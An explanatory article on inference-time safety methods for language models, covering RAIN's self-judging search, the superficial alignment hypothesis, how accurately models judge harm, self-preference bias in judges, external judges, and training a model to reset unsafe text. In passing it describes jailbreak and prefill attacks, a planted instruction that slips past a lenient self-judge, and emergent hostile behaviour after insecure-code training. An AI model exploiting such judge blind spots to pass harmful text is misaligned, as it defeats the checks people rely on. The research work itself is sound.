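RAIN explores B next. The table follows the search on the assumption that every text starting with B scores +1.

| Pass | A: value, visits | A: score | B: value, visits | B: score | Branch explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1, 1 | −0.40 | 0, 0 | 0.60 | B |
| 3 | −1, 1 | −0.15 | +1, 1 | 1.42 | B |
| 4 | −1, 1 | 0.04 | +1, 2 | 1.35 | B |

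From the third pass on, RAIN continues past B to one of its continuations, so the model judges a longer text each time. A's score gradually rises because the total number of visits grows while A's count stays at one. If nothing else changes, the search returns to A after B's thirteenth visit. This keeps the search from abandoning a branch because of a single bad judgment.

P-Aligner's formula has no counterpart to p, which in RAIN keeps the search close to what the model would naturally write. Without p, the search would explore odd or garbled openings as much as fluent ones, and garbled text is often harmless.

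### Sharing a verdict between similar branches

Each verdict costs a run of the model, so RAIN spreads it to other branches where it can. When the model judges a text, RAIN compares each branch on the path with its siblings, the other branches at the same fork. If the embeddings are similar enough, it updates the sibling too:

new v = (n × v + w × score) / (n + w)

new n = n + w

Here w is the similarity multiplied by a constant γ, which Li and colleagues set to 0.2, so evaluating one branch counts as at most a fifth of a visit to another.

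Li and colleagues illustrate this with the text "To rob a bank", which the model judges harmful. The branch "To rob" gets a value of −1 and one visit. Its sibling "For robbing" has a similarity of 0.5 to it, and they put the sibling's new value at −0.5. But their formula gives −1, because a branch without visits has no earlier value to average with.

This update can steer the search away from a branch that the model has never judged. Suppose that the two Wi-Fi openings also had a similarity of 0.5 and that this was enough to trigger the update. After the first pass, B would have a value of −1 and a tenth of a visit. Its score would be −0.43, slightly below A's −0.37, so RAIN would go back to A and try a continuation of it. If the model then judged B even once, the result would largely replace the borrowed value.

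RAIN gets its embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a small model that turns text into numbers. Li and colleagues describe the capacity for alignment as entirely self-contained, which needs slight qualification because RAIN uses this second model. However, Sentence-BERT only measures how similar two texts are and does not judge whether they are harmful.

If all the branches at a fork have low values and similar embeddings, RAIN samples another one. For the Wi-Fi request, the first few openings might each name a different hacking tool, so choosing among them would achieve little.

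### Committing to the next words

The inner loop runs for a minimum number of passes. It then stops once the most-visited branch at the root has a value above a set threshold, or when it reaches a maximum number of passes. The outer loop then adds the most-visited branch to the answer. RAIN chooses by visits rather than value because a branch visited only once may have a high value by chance, whereas a branch gets many visits only if it keeps scoring well.

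The paper describes this last step in two ways. In the formal algorithm, RAIN takes the most-visited branch, but in the main text it picks a branch at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts. The difference matters for safety because if B had 12 visits and A had 3, the random version would still commit to A, "Download a tool that", one time in five.

If the search reaches its maximum without finding a branch above the threshold, both versions of RAIN commit to the most-visited branch, even if the model has judged everything so far to be harmful. An operator who wanted a stronger safeguard could insert a stock refusal at that point instead.

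### Results on sensitive questions

Li and colleagues tested RAIN mainly on open models from 2023 and earlier, which are far weaker than current ones. Most were base models without safety training. The questions came from the HH-RLHF dataset, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Model | Harmlessness rate, ordinary generation | Harmlessness rate, RAIN | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
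| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 69.3% | 14% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 86.6% | 29% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 91.1% | 98.3% | 81% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 97.0% | 83% |

RAIN removed about five in six of LLaMA 30B's harmful answers but only one in seven of LLaMA 7B's. It did no better than ordinary generation on the two smallest models, GPT-neo 1.3B and 2.7B. Helpfulness rates held steady for the larger models and fell slightly for the smaller ones.

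To check GPT-4's judgments, ten people who had no part in the research rated answers from LLaMA-2 13B. They saw the two sets of answers in shuffled order. By their ratings, RAIN raised the harmlessness rate from 89.5% to 96.6%, a gain of 7.1 points. The gain was 7.2 points by GPT-4's ratings.

The published examples suggest how RAIN can make a model safer without making it less helpful. When a user asked for a music producer's home address, the model supplied one under ordinary generation, but with RAIN it said it didn't have the address and suggested the producer's official website. Asked why "most southerners are mutts", the model agreed with the premise under ordinary generation, but with RAIN it described southerners as a diverse group with many descendants of immigrants. It gave a bare refusal only to a question about crashing a plane into a skyscraper. A few chosen examples can't show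 how common each kind of answer was, and a helpfulness rate doesn't distinguish a good redirection from a poor one.

Li and colleagues also compared RAIN on LLaMA 30B with two training methods, RLHF and RLAIF, which uses a model's preferences instead of people's. They describe RAIN's harmlessness rate as comparable to both, if not better. This is a strong result for a method without training, but they trained the competing models themselves, and a developer with more data and more RLHF experience might well have produced a safer model. The comparison also covered only harmlessness, and developers use RLHF to improve much else.

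### Other goals, and which parts of the search matter

Changing the self-evaluation question gives RAIN a different goal. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model evaluated whether its own answers were truthful. For LLaMA-2-chat 13B, which had already been through safety training, the share of truthful answers rose from 69.2% to 74.1%, and almost all answers remained informative.

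In one case, the model had claimed that the platypus and the echidna have no backbone, but with RAIN it correctly answered that all mammals are vertebrates. In another published example, the model had said that a circle of salt protects against negative energies. With RAIN, it correctly denied that salt has magical properties, but self-evaluation did not catch its false claim that salt "cannot be used to create circles or other shapes".

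The third goal was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. RAIN raised the share of positive reviews from 62.1% to 82.1% with LLaMA 7B, from 72.5% to 94.4% with Alpaca 7B and from 64.4% to 89.1% with Vicuna 7B. These gains are much larger than LLaMA 7B's five-point gain on harmlessness, so small models can benefit from the search. This is probably because a 7B model can classify film reviews as positive or negative, but is barely better than chance at recognising harm in its own answers.

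To find out which parts of the search matter, Li and colleagues removed three of them one after another. They measured the attack success rate on LLaMA-2-chat 13B under the same static attack as elsewhere in the paper.

| Version of RAIN | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19% |
| Without sharing verdicts between similar branches | 22% |
| Also without adding branches | 25% |
| Also without the exploration term (c = 0) | 27% |

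Each part helps by two or three points. Because Li and colleagues removed the parts cumulatively, the figures don't measure how much any one part would contribute alone. They also give no rate for the same model without RAIN, so the experiment doesn't show how much the basic cycle of judging and rewinding achieves. That cycle is presumably responsible for most of the benefit, since they did make this comparison on three Vicuna models, and RAIN reduced attack success by much more than eight points on two of them.

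### Does the frozen model already contain the safe answer?

RAIN can only choose among continuations that the frozen model proposes. If each sample has a 10% chance of being safe, ten samples will include at least one safe continuation 65% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that falls to 1%, and even a perfect judge would usually have no safe continuation to choose.

Searching in short pieces makes this requirement easier to meet. Suppose an answer consists of ten pieces and each sampled piece is safe 20% of the time, whatever came before it. A complete answer will be safe about once in ten million attempts. But if the search samples 20 candidates for each piece and always identifies a safe one when there is one, it will complete a safe answer 89% of the time. This may partly explain why RAIN did better than having the model select from 500 complete answers. Real answers are less extreme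 than this example because a safe opening makes a safe continuation more likely.

Li and colleagues expect safe text to be there because of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a few months earlier in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", the first stage of training, and later training only teaches the model which of its many learned styles to use with people. Li and colleagues therefore reason that choosing a style shouldn't require changing the weights.

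Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training a 65B LLaMA base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers. People rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65%. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with harmful requests, but the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent, and did worst when that intent was implicit.

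More direct evidence comes from comparing models before and after alignment. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 prompts and checked how the base model would have ranked each token the chat model chose. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or part of refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models differed most near the start of the answer.

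These percentages overstate how similar the two models' answers would be. At every position, the base model was given the chat model's text so far, so it only had to continue a good answer. Writing on its own, it might have diverged at the third token and never returned to a similar answer. The result is still encouraging for RAIN, because once a search has replaced a few early tokens, the model may produce the rest of a safe answer with almost no further searching.

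Lin and colleagues also found that prompting alone could achieve much of what alignment training does. They gave base models a fixed prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a careful assistant. Strong base models such as Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B then gave answers as good as or better than those of their trained chat versions.

The case is strongest for refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues gave base models 330 harmful instructions and forced their answers to begin with a set phrase. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time without a set phrase, 14.4% with "I apologize", and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer phrase reduced Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models must therefore have learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

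### Where selecting among behaviours falls short

The hypothesis explains other abilities less well. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call it "at best, an over-simplification" in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained base models on increasing numbers of examples. Formatting mistakes nearly disappeared after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added thousands more.

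They also found a reason why earlier tests had looked favourable. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers to these problems 84.4% of the time. Those answers read like a good assistant's, and GPT-4o favoured them for that even when the arithmetic was wrong. Much of the support for the hypothesis came from comparisons of this kind.

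Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is a matter of style. They retrained only the output layer of a base model to imitate the chat version of the same model. This layer is the last step, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible token. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B.

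| Version | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Mathematics problems solved | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base model with Lin and colleagues' prompt | 7% | 4.9% | 41% |
| Base model trained on the LIMA examples | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base model with retrained output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat model | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

With the new output layer, the model was as safe as the chat model on this test but achieved only about half of its improvement in mathematics. In a bakery-order problem from the test set shared by the 13B and 7B experiments, the model with the new layer laid out the calculation as neatly as the chat model and got each item right, but added $204, $160 and $330 to make $894 instead of $694.

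The LIMA row shows the risk of relying on the hypothesis to make a model safe. Training on those 1,000 examples made Llama-2-7B more likely to answer harmful requests, presumably because nearly all of them demonstrate being helpful. A base model can evidently either refuse such requests or comply with them, so a method that selects among its behaviours can select the wrong one.

### Present in the model, but how hard to reach?

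Part of this dispute is about what it means for a model to have an ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the question with one that has a numerical answer. They ask how long a program has to be to reach a given score on a task, if it can use the model's weights:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given weights θ

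The program can contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, and everything in it counts towards the length. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the weights.

By this measure, base models already have much of the ability to solve these problems. The base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems unaided, and a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The best results took much longer programs, and one 3B model's performance levelled off only at around six gigabytes. After post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pre-training, programs of about a kilobyte were enough to get close to a model's best score. Post-training therefore made it easy to reach the good performance that pre-training had made possible. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so these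 lengths are upper limits. The models had also seen GSM8K training problems during post-training, which may explain part of the effect.

The definition is also consistent with the finding that reasoning keeps improving with more examples, because a task can have a low complexity at 70% accuracy and a very high one at 95%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't measure safety, but RAIN would count as a short program, since it consists of a search procedure and a two-sentence question. But the measure ignores running time, and RAIN makes up for its short length by running the model many times for each piece of text.

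The same question comes up in research on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. Retested without the training, the model solved 23.5% of them on a single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. The training had mostly made rare successes common, although much longer training did add modest new ability.

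In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of training depends on what the model can already do. If complete solutions already appear among the model's samples, training can make them more frequent. If the model can carry out each step but never combines them, training on outcomes may fail because there is no success to reward. If the model lacks one of the steps, it has to learn that step first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some had mastered every step but learned nothing until a little direct practice at combining steps produced the first successes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an artificial game, where the result depended on how many groups of attempts could be expected to contain a success.

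RAIN has one advantage over training, which is that it can assemble a safe answer from pieces without ever having sampled the whole answer. But it never changes the model's weights, so unlike training, it can't add a skill the model lacks.

Even base models can refuse, but a safe model also has to know when to refuse. Qi and colleagues got these refusals by forcing the same opening onto every response, which in a product would turn away harmless requests along with dangerous ones. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* describes safety training as teaching a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it.

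In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest where that judgement might come from. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. One piece of evidence is that training a model to write insecure code can make it express hostile aims in unrelated conversations, as if it had taken on the character of someone who would sabotage code. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. If it is broadly right, a base model has learned both how a careless person would write a dangerous answer and how a careful person would judge it.

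RAIN's question about harm is meant to draw on that judgement. The results for LLaMA 7B suggest that training on the writing of many careful people isn't always enough. The model could have produced harmless answers to most of the questions, but it often failed to recognise which of its answers were harmless.

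## How good must a model's judgement of its own text be?

RAIN relies on the target model to recognise harm in its own text. Li and colleagues measured how well models do this by comparing their verdicts on HH-RLHF answers with GPT-4's. LLaMA 7B and LLaMA-2 7B each agreed with GPT-4 52% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. Agreement was 60% and 61% for the two 13B models, 81% for LLaMA 30B, 84% for LLaMA 65B and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B.

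The RAIN paper also tests a simpler use of self-evaluation, best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes 500 complete answers to each question and picks the one it prefers. This left LLaMA 7B's harmlessness rate at 64.4% and raised LLaMA 30B's from 82.2% to 88.1%. RAIN did better with both models, so the way a system uses the model's judgements matters as well as their accuracy.

### What one verdict is worth

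Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what to expect from a judge of a given accuracy. Let h be the share of a model's answers that are harmless, and suppose the judge is right with the same probability, a, on harmful and harmless text. Among the answers it accepts, the harmless share is then

h·a / [ h·a + (1 − h)(1 − a) ]

For LLaMA 7B, the predicted harmlessness rate is (0.644 × 0.52) / (0.644 × 0.52 + 0.356 × 0.48), or about 66%. For LLaMA 30B, it is about 95%. The table compares these predictions with the measured rates.

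| Model | Accuracy of self-evaluation | Ordinary generation | One accepted answer (calculated) | Best of 500 | RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 66.2% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% | 91.1% | 94.1% | – | 98.3% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 95.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

Generating more answers doesn't raise the calculated figures. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of returning a good answer when a system draws N samples and picks at random among those the judge accepts:

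(share of accepted answers that are good) × [ 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ ]

Here s is the chance that the judge accepts a sample, so the bracketed term is the chance that it accepts at least one. LLaMA 7B would accept about half its own answers, so ten samples would bring this term to 99.9%, and the other 490 would add almost nothing. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already found such a ceiling in programming, where some faulty programs pass the tests. Iyengar's experiments cover mathematics, science and code, but the formula should also hold for harm if the samples are independent.

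The same rule gives the accuracy needed for a particular target. Accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is harmless by a / (1 − a). To reduce harmful answers from 10% to 1%, the odds must rise from 9 to 99, which requires an accuracy of about 92%. Reducing them to 0.1% requires an accuracy of about 99%.

These figures assume the judge is equally accurate on harmless and harmful text. A judge that isn't can do much better or worse than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose 90% of answers are harmless, and a very strict judge accepts only half of those but just 0.5% of the harmful ones. It is right only 55% of the time, yet 99.9% of the answers it accepts are harmless. For a judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds, that share is 99.4%. With enough samples, safety is limited by how often the judge accepts harmful answers, since rejecting harmless ones mostly adds computing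 time.

### Why the measured results differ

Best-of-500 did worse than the calculation predicts, probably mainly because it chose badly among the answers it sampled. LLaMA 30B's ordinary answers were already harmless 82% of the time, so on most questions there should have been hundreds of harmless answers to choose from. Li and colleagues suggest instead that there are too many possible answers for random sampling to search, which may be true of questions that the model nearly always answers harmfully. The paper doesn't discuss the several possible reasons for choosing badly.

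The model may be worse at recognising harmful text than harmless text. Li and colleagues give a single accuracy for each model. If LLaMA 30B recognised 90% of harmless answers but only 39% of harmful ones, it would still be right 81% of the time on its ordinary answers, and 87% of the answers it accepted would be harmless, close to the measured 88.1%. Calling every answer harmless would have been right 82% of the time on the same answers.

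Harmful answers may also be concentrated in a few questions, where even a perfect judge would have almost no harmless answers to pick. Iyengar found a similar pattern in mathematics. Llama-3-8B solved problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

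Picking the answer with the highest score can also select the judge's mistakes. If 80 of 100 answers are harmless, and the judge gives its top mark to eight harmless answers and four harmful ones with a reassuring tone, then an answer with the top mark is harmless only 67% of the time, compared with 80% for one picked at random. Iyengar proves that as the number of samples grows, the result depends only on how often the judge's very highest scores are right.

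RAIN did better than the calculation for a single verdict predicts, probably because it collects many verdicts on different continuations before committing to a few words. If verdicts were independent, a majority of five would be right 95% of the time when each was right 81% of the time. With verdicts at 52%, even a majority of 25 would be right only 58% of the time. RAIN's harmlessness rates match those expected from a single verdict with an accuracy of 56% for LLaMA 7B, 60% for LLaMA-2 7B, 85% for LLaMA-2 13B and 88% for LLaMA 30B. Searching in short pieces may explain part of RAIN's performance.

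The figures for the smallest models are uncertain. All but one of the measured rates match a whole number of answers out of 202, so the test probably had about 200 questions. LLaMA 7B's gain with RAIN would then be about ten answers, which could be due to chance.

Repeated verdicts can also lower the share of accepted answers that are harmless when the judge's errors are not independent. Suppose half of all answers are harmful. The judge accepts any harmless answer 80% of the time. It accepts half of the harmful ones 60% of the time and never accepts the others. With one verdict, 73% of accepted answers are harmless. A majority vote over very many verdicts accepts every answer that the judge accepts more than half the time. That includes all the harmless answers and half of the harmful ones, so the share falls to 67%. Iyengar found that real judge models have this problem on a set of mathematics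 questions but not on a set of science questions. On the mathematics questions, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

### How well newer models judge their own text

Newer models can often identify harmful requests that they fail to resist. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, gave seven models 500 harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Qwen2.5-72B classified every request as harmful when asked to judge it, but resisted only 21% of them when asked to respond. This is encouraging for self-evaluation because it suggests that the model can detect harm better than its answers show. But judging an answer is harder than judging a request, because a harmful request can get a harmless answer and RAIN must often judge an answer from only its first few words.

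Evidence on answers is more mixed. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) compared model verdicts with human labels on 7,040 answers that other models had given to unsafe requests, and the two agreed 70.5% of the time. People had labelled 69.6% of the answers harmless, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well.

Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. Whether a reply could hurt someone in distress is a much subtler question than whether it explains how to make a weapon. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority vote of three large open models matched human labels about 94% of the time, on samples split evenly between harmful and harmless answers. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two models judging whether AI counsellors' replies were harmful agreed with each other between 41% and 62% of the time, depending on the counsellor.

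Models also tend to favour their own text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that most model judges preferred answers from their own model or model family more than people did, even after subtracting the amount by which unrelated judges also preferred those answers more than people did. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how good each model's answers were. *MHSafeEval* found no sign of such favouritism, but it looked at agreement between two judges, which is an indirect test.

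The same model writes all of RAIN's candidates, so this bias wouldn't change which one scored highest if it raised all their scores equally. It could still end the search too early, because RAIN stops once a branch's value passes a threshold. A bias that raised the scores of bad text more would do more damage, and there is some evidence that this happens.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same text or action in different positions in a conversation. Models were more lenient when the text or action appeared as something they had just produced than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction to do something unsafe. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself.

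In a test on software fixes, ratings given in a new conversation ranked a working fix above a failing one 99% of the time. When the model wrote and rated the fix in the same reply, this fell to 89%, mainly because it rated failing fixes higher. Extra reasoning before the rating didn't consistently help. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that reasoning models favour their own answers, and that this bias isn't necessarily weaker than in ordinary models.

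A simple remedy is to present the text in a new conversation. RAIN nearly does this already, since it quotes the exchange inside a separate question. Adding the question to the end of the existing conversation would save computation but probably produce worse verdicts. Disguising the author's style also helps. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that changing a few words made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong or unsafe answers. The bias didn't disappear, because judges could still recognise their own answers by the opinions in them.

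### Using another model as the judge

With a separate judge, the target model does not need to recognise harm itself, so a weak model can be paired with a strong judge. The judge's blind spots also differ, at least partly, from the target model's. But the defence is no longer self-contained, and any error in the judge affects every model that uses it.

In *SAFFRON-1* (2025), Qiu, Li and colleagues guided Llama 3 8B with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small Meta model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Their attack forced each answer to begin with ten tokens of compliance, and Llama 3 8B then wrote up to 32 more. They gave every search method the same amount of computation.

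| Method | Attack success rate, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success rate, Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N sampling | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial answers and repeatedly extends the most promising, did worse here than best-of-N, as did tree search, whereas RAIN had beaten best-of-500. Qiu and colleagues explain that a tree search must run the judge on every branch, while best-of-N runs it once per answer, so the same computation produces many more answers. The choice of judge probably matters too, since Llama Guard can pick out a safe answer among complete ones and LLaMA 7B could not. Answers of 32 tokens also leave little room for guided search to help, and neither of the older searches was RAIN.

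SAFFRON-1 is a beam search with a cheaper way of consulting the judge. An ordinary judge gives one score to one text, so comparing 50 possible next tokens takes 50 calls. Qiu and colleagues retrained Llama Guard to predict the scores for all possible next tokens in one call. For a text s followed by token a, training minimises

( M(s)ₐ − R(sa) )²

R(sa) is the original judge's score for the text s with token a added, and M(s)ₐ is the new judge's prediction of that score before the token is added. The new judge was trained on four million such scores. The search never chooses tokens that were absent from the training text, because their predicted scores would be meaningless.

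Searching over 64 partial answers instead of one reduced the attack success rate on Harmful HEx-PHI from 82.7% to 33.6%. The new judge's predictions were mostly within one point of Llama Guard's on a scale from −10 to 10, so it presumably makes most of the same mistakes. It also works only with target models that divide text into the same tokens as the judge does.

### What "almost surely safe" assumes

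Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) go further in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* and prove that answers will be safe with a probability approaching one. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget. A separate cost model assigns a cost of zero or more to each new piece of text, and the method subtracts it from the remaining budget. With costs of 4, 3 and 5, a budget of 10 falls to 6, then 3, then −2. Once the budget reaches zero or less, the method treats the answer as infinitely bad.

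The proof follows from that infinite penalty. If a method of generating answers had any nonzero chance of exceeding the budget, its expected cost would be infinite. So if the lowest possible expected cost is finite, a method that achieves it stays within the budget almost surely.

"Safe" in this theorem means only that the cost model's total stays within the budget. A dangerous instruction counts as safe if the cost model gives it a cost of zero. The proof assumes that an answer within the budget is always available and that the method finds the best way of generating answers. In practice, InferenceGuard uses a large finite penalty and a beam search over a limited number of samples, sometimes with a small trained network that predicts whether a partial answer will stay within the budget.

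In practice, 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, stayed within the budget, as did 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which has safety training. Nearly one in eleven of Alpaca-7B's answers therefore exceeded the budget, which an ideal version would almost never do according to the theorem. The same cost model guided the search and measured the result, so these figures don't show how many answers a person would call harmful. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

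### Choosing between a safe answer and a useful one

A judge that considers only harm tends to favour refusals. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh give the example of someone who asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home. One answer explains how to mix two cleaning products, which produces a toxic gas. Another says only that chemical reactions are dangerous. The best answer suggests baking soda and vinegar.

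Their method, Safety Game, gives each candidate answer a helpfulness score and a risk score, and compares both with those of a stock refusal. Let Mᵢ be the extra helpfulness of answer i and Δᵢ its extra risk. The method assigns each answer a probability πᵢ so as to

maximise Σ πᵢMᵢ, subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T

where T is the operator's risk budget. It then draws an answer at random using those probabilities, or returns the refusal if it finds no solution. The name comes from game theory. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive the rule from a game in which the model must commit to an answer without knowing whether the user means harm.

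Because the limit applies to the average, the method can return an answer that exceeds it. Suppose answer A has M = 4 and Δ = 3, answer B has M = 2 and Δ = 0.5, and T = 1. The best solution gives A a probability of 20%, even though A has three times the permitted risk. An operator can avoid this by always returning the most probable answer, which is B here.

By default, the target model scores the candidates itself. The method asks it whether an answer is potentially harmful and takes the logarithm of the probability of "yes", relative to "no". This requires token probabilities, so a customer with only black-box access would need an outside judge. Averaging logarithms also understates large risks. If half the answers have a risk of 90% and the other half 0.1%, the average risk is 45%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only 3%.

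Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that the method can tolerate limited errors in the risk scores. If no score is wrong by more than ε, then enforcing a budget of T − 2ε keeps the true total within T. The budget drops by 2ε because Δᵢ is the difference between two scores, each of which may be wrong by up to ε. Mistaking a risk of 90% for one of 1% is an error of 4.5 on the logarithmic scale, and allowing for it would mean lowering the budget by 9. The theorem is therefore much more useful for small errors than for the confident mistakes that cause most concern.

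How well Safety Game worked depended heavily on the model doing the scoring. In a test with 440 unsafe requests and 16 existing answers to each, choosing at random would have produced a harmful answer 30% of the time. Safety Game reduced this to 5% with LLaMA-2 7B and 17% with Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it to 42% with Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were unreliable.

With Llama Guard 3 8B as an outside judge, picking the answer with the best safety score gave a harmless answer to 436 of the 440 requests. Safety Game gave harmless answers to 419, but its refusals were slightly more informative, scoring 2.11 out of 3 against 1.99. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also compared Safety Game with a filter that rejects every answer above a fixed risk and picks the most helpful of the rest. They report 338 harmless answers for the best filter, but their table lists 392 at the same setting, so Safety Game's lead is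 either 81 or 27 requests.

The value of T matters at least as much as the selection rule. With T at zero, which should allow no more risk than a refusal, Safety Game chose harmful answers 40% of the time, more often than random choice. It did well only when T was well below zero, and Nguyen and Tran-Thanh had to tune T on a small sample for each task. At the setting they chose, the method rarely refused reasonable requests. It returned the stock refusal for three of 100 ordinary or borderline requests, compared with none when the most helpful answer was always picked.

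## Can a model be trained to take back unsafe text by itself?

RAIN leaves the target model's weights unchanged but has to run a search for every answer. A developer who can change the weights can instead train the model to cancel its own unsafe text as it writes. The trained model produces each answer in one pass, without a search or a separate self-evaluation, but the developer has to repeat the training for every new model.

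### A token that cancels the answer

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave the model an extra "reset" token that it can produce at any point. After a reset, the model starts a new answer, and the software returns only that answer. In one of their examples, a user asked for a manifesto urging union workers to commit violence. The model wrote "Sure," and reset, then asked what the user wanted and why, "in a non-violent way". A model trained on the same data without resets wrote the manifesto.

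The probability of the reset token at each position serves as an estimate of whether the text so far is unsafe. Unlike in RAIN, the cancelled text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which Zhang and colleagues think can help it write a safer one. They allowed only one reset per answer so that they could train the model with standard methods. In their tests, one reset seemed to be enough, because the second attempt was almost always safe.

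The safety data came from HH-RLHF. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated the preferred response safe and the rejected one unsafe. This removed about 90% of the data, leaving 1,367 pairs, which they mixed with 12,260 pairs about general helpfulness. They then cut each unsafe response at random points until the classifier rated the fragment unsafe. A very short fragment shows no sign of harm, while a very long one would teach the model to write a lot of harmful text before resetting.

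In the first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. For a prompt x, a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe fragment u, training minimises

L = −log p(reset, y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x)

The first term teaches the model to reset after the unsafe fragment u and then give the safe response. The second teaches it to give the safe response from the start. Neither term includes the probability of u, so the model doesn't learn to write the fragment.

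The second stage is DPO, with two kinds of preference pair.

| Situation | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A reset is needed | Unsafe fragment, reset, safe response | The whole unsafe response |
| A reset is needless | The whole safe response | Start of the safe response, reset, unsafe response |

### Why supervised training did little

Zhang and colleagues started from base models and tested them on 1,033 harmful prompts. The comparison models had the same training data but no resets.

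| Model and training | Unsafe answers without resets | Unsafe answers with resets | Prompts on which the model reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, supervised only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised and DPO | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, supervised only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, supervised and DPO | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

With both stages, Llama's unsafe answers fell from 54 to 15 and Gemma's from 112 to 63. (The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting rate as 6.1%, but the results for the separate prompt sets give 5.2% overall.) On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training data and judged the answers, so the test would miss any harm the classifier doesn't recognise.

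After supervised training alone, Llama reset on about two of the 1,033 prompts and gave about 50 unsafe answers. It had learned how to reset, since it did so two-thirds of the time when an attacker supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, but it rarely reset after text it had written itself. One likely reason is that the unsafe fragments in its training came from other models, and its own unsafe text may read differently. Another is that the test always chose the most probable token, so a reset with a 30% probability at every position would never happen if another token was always more probable.

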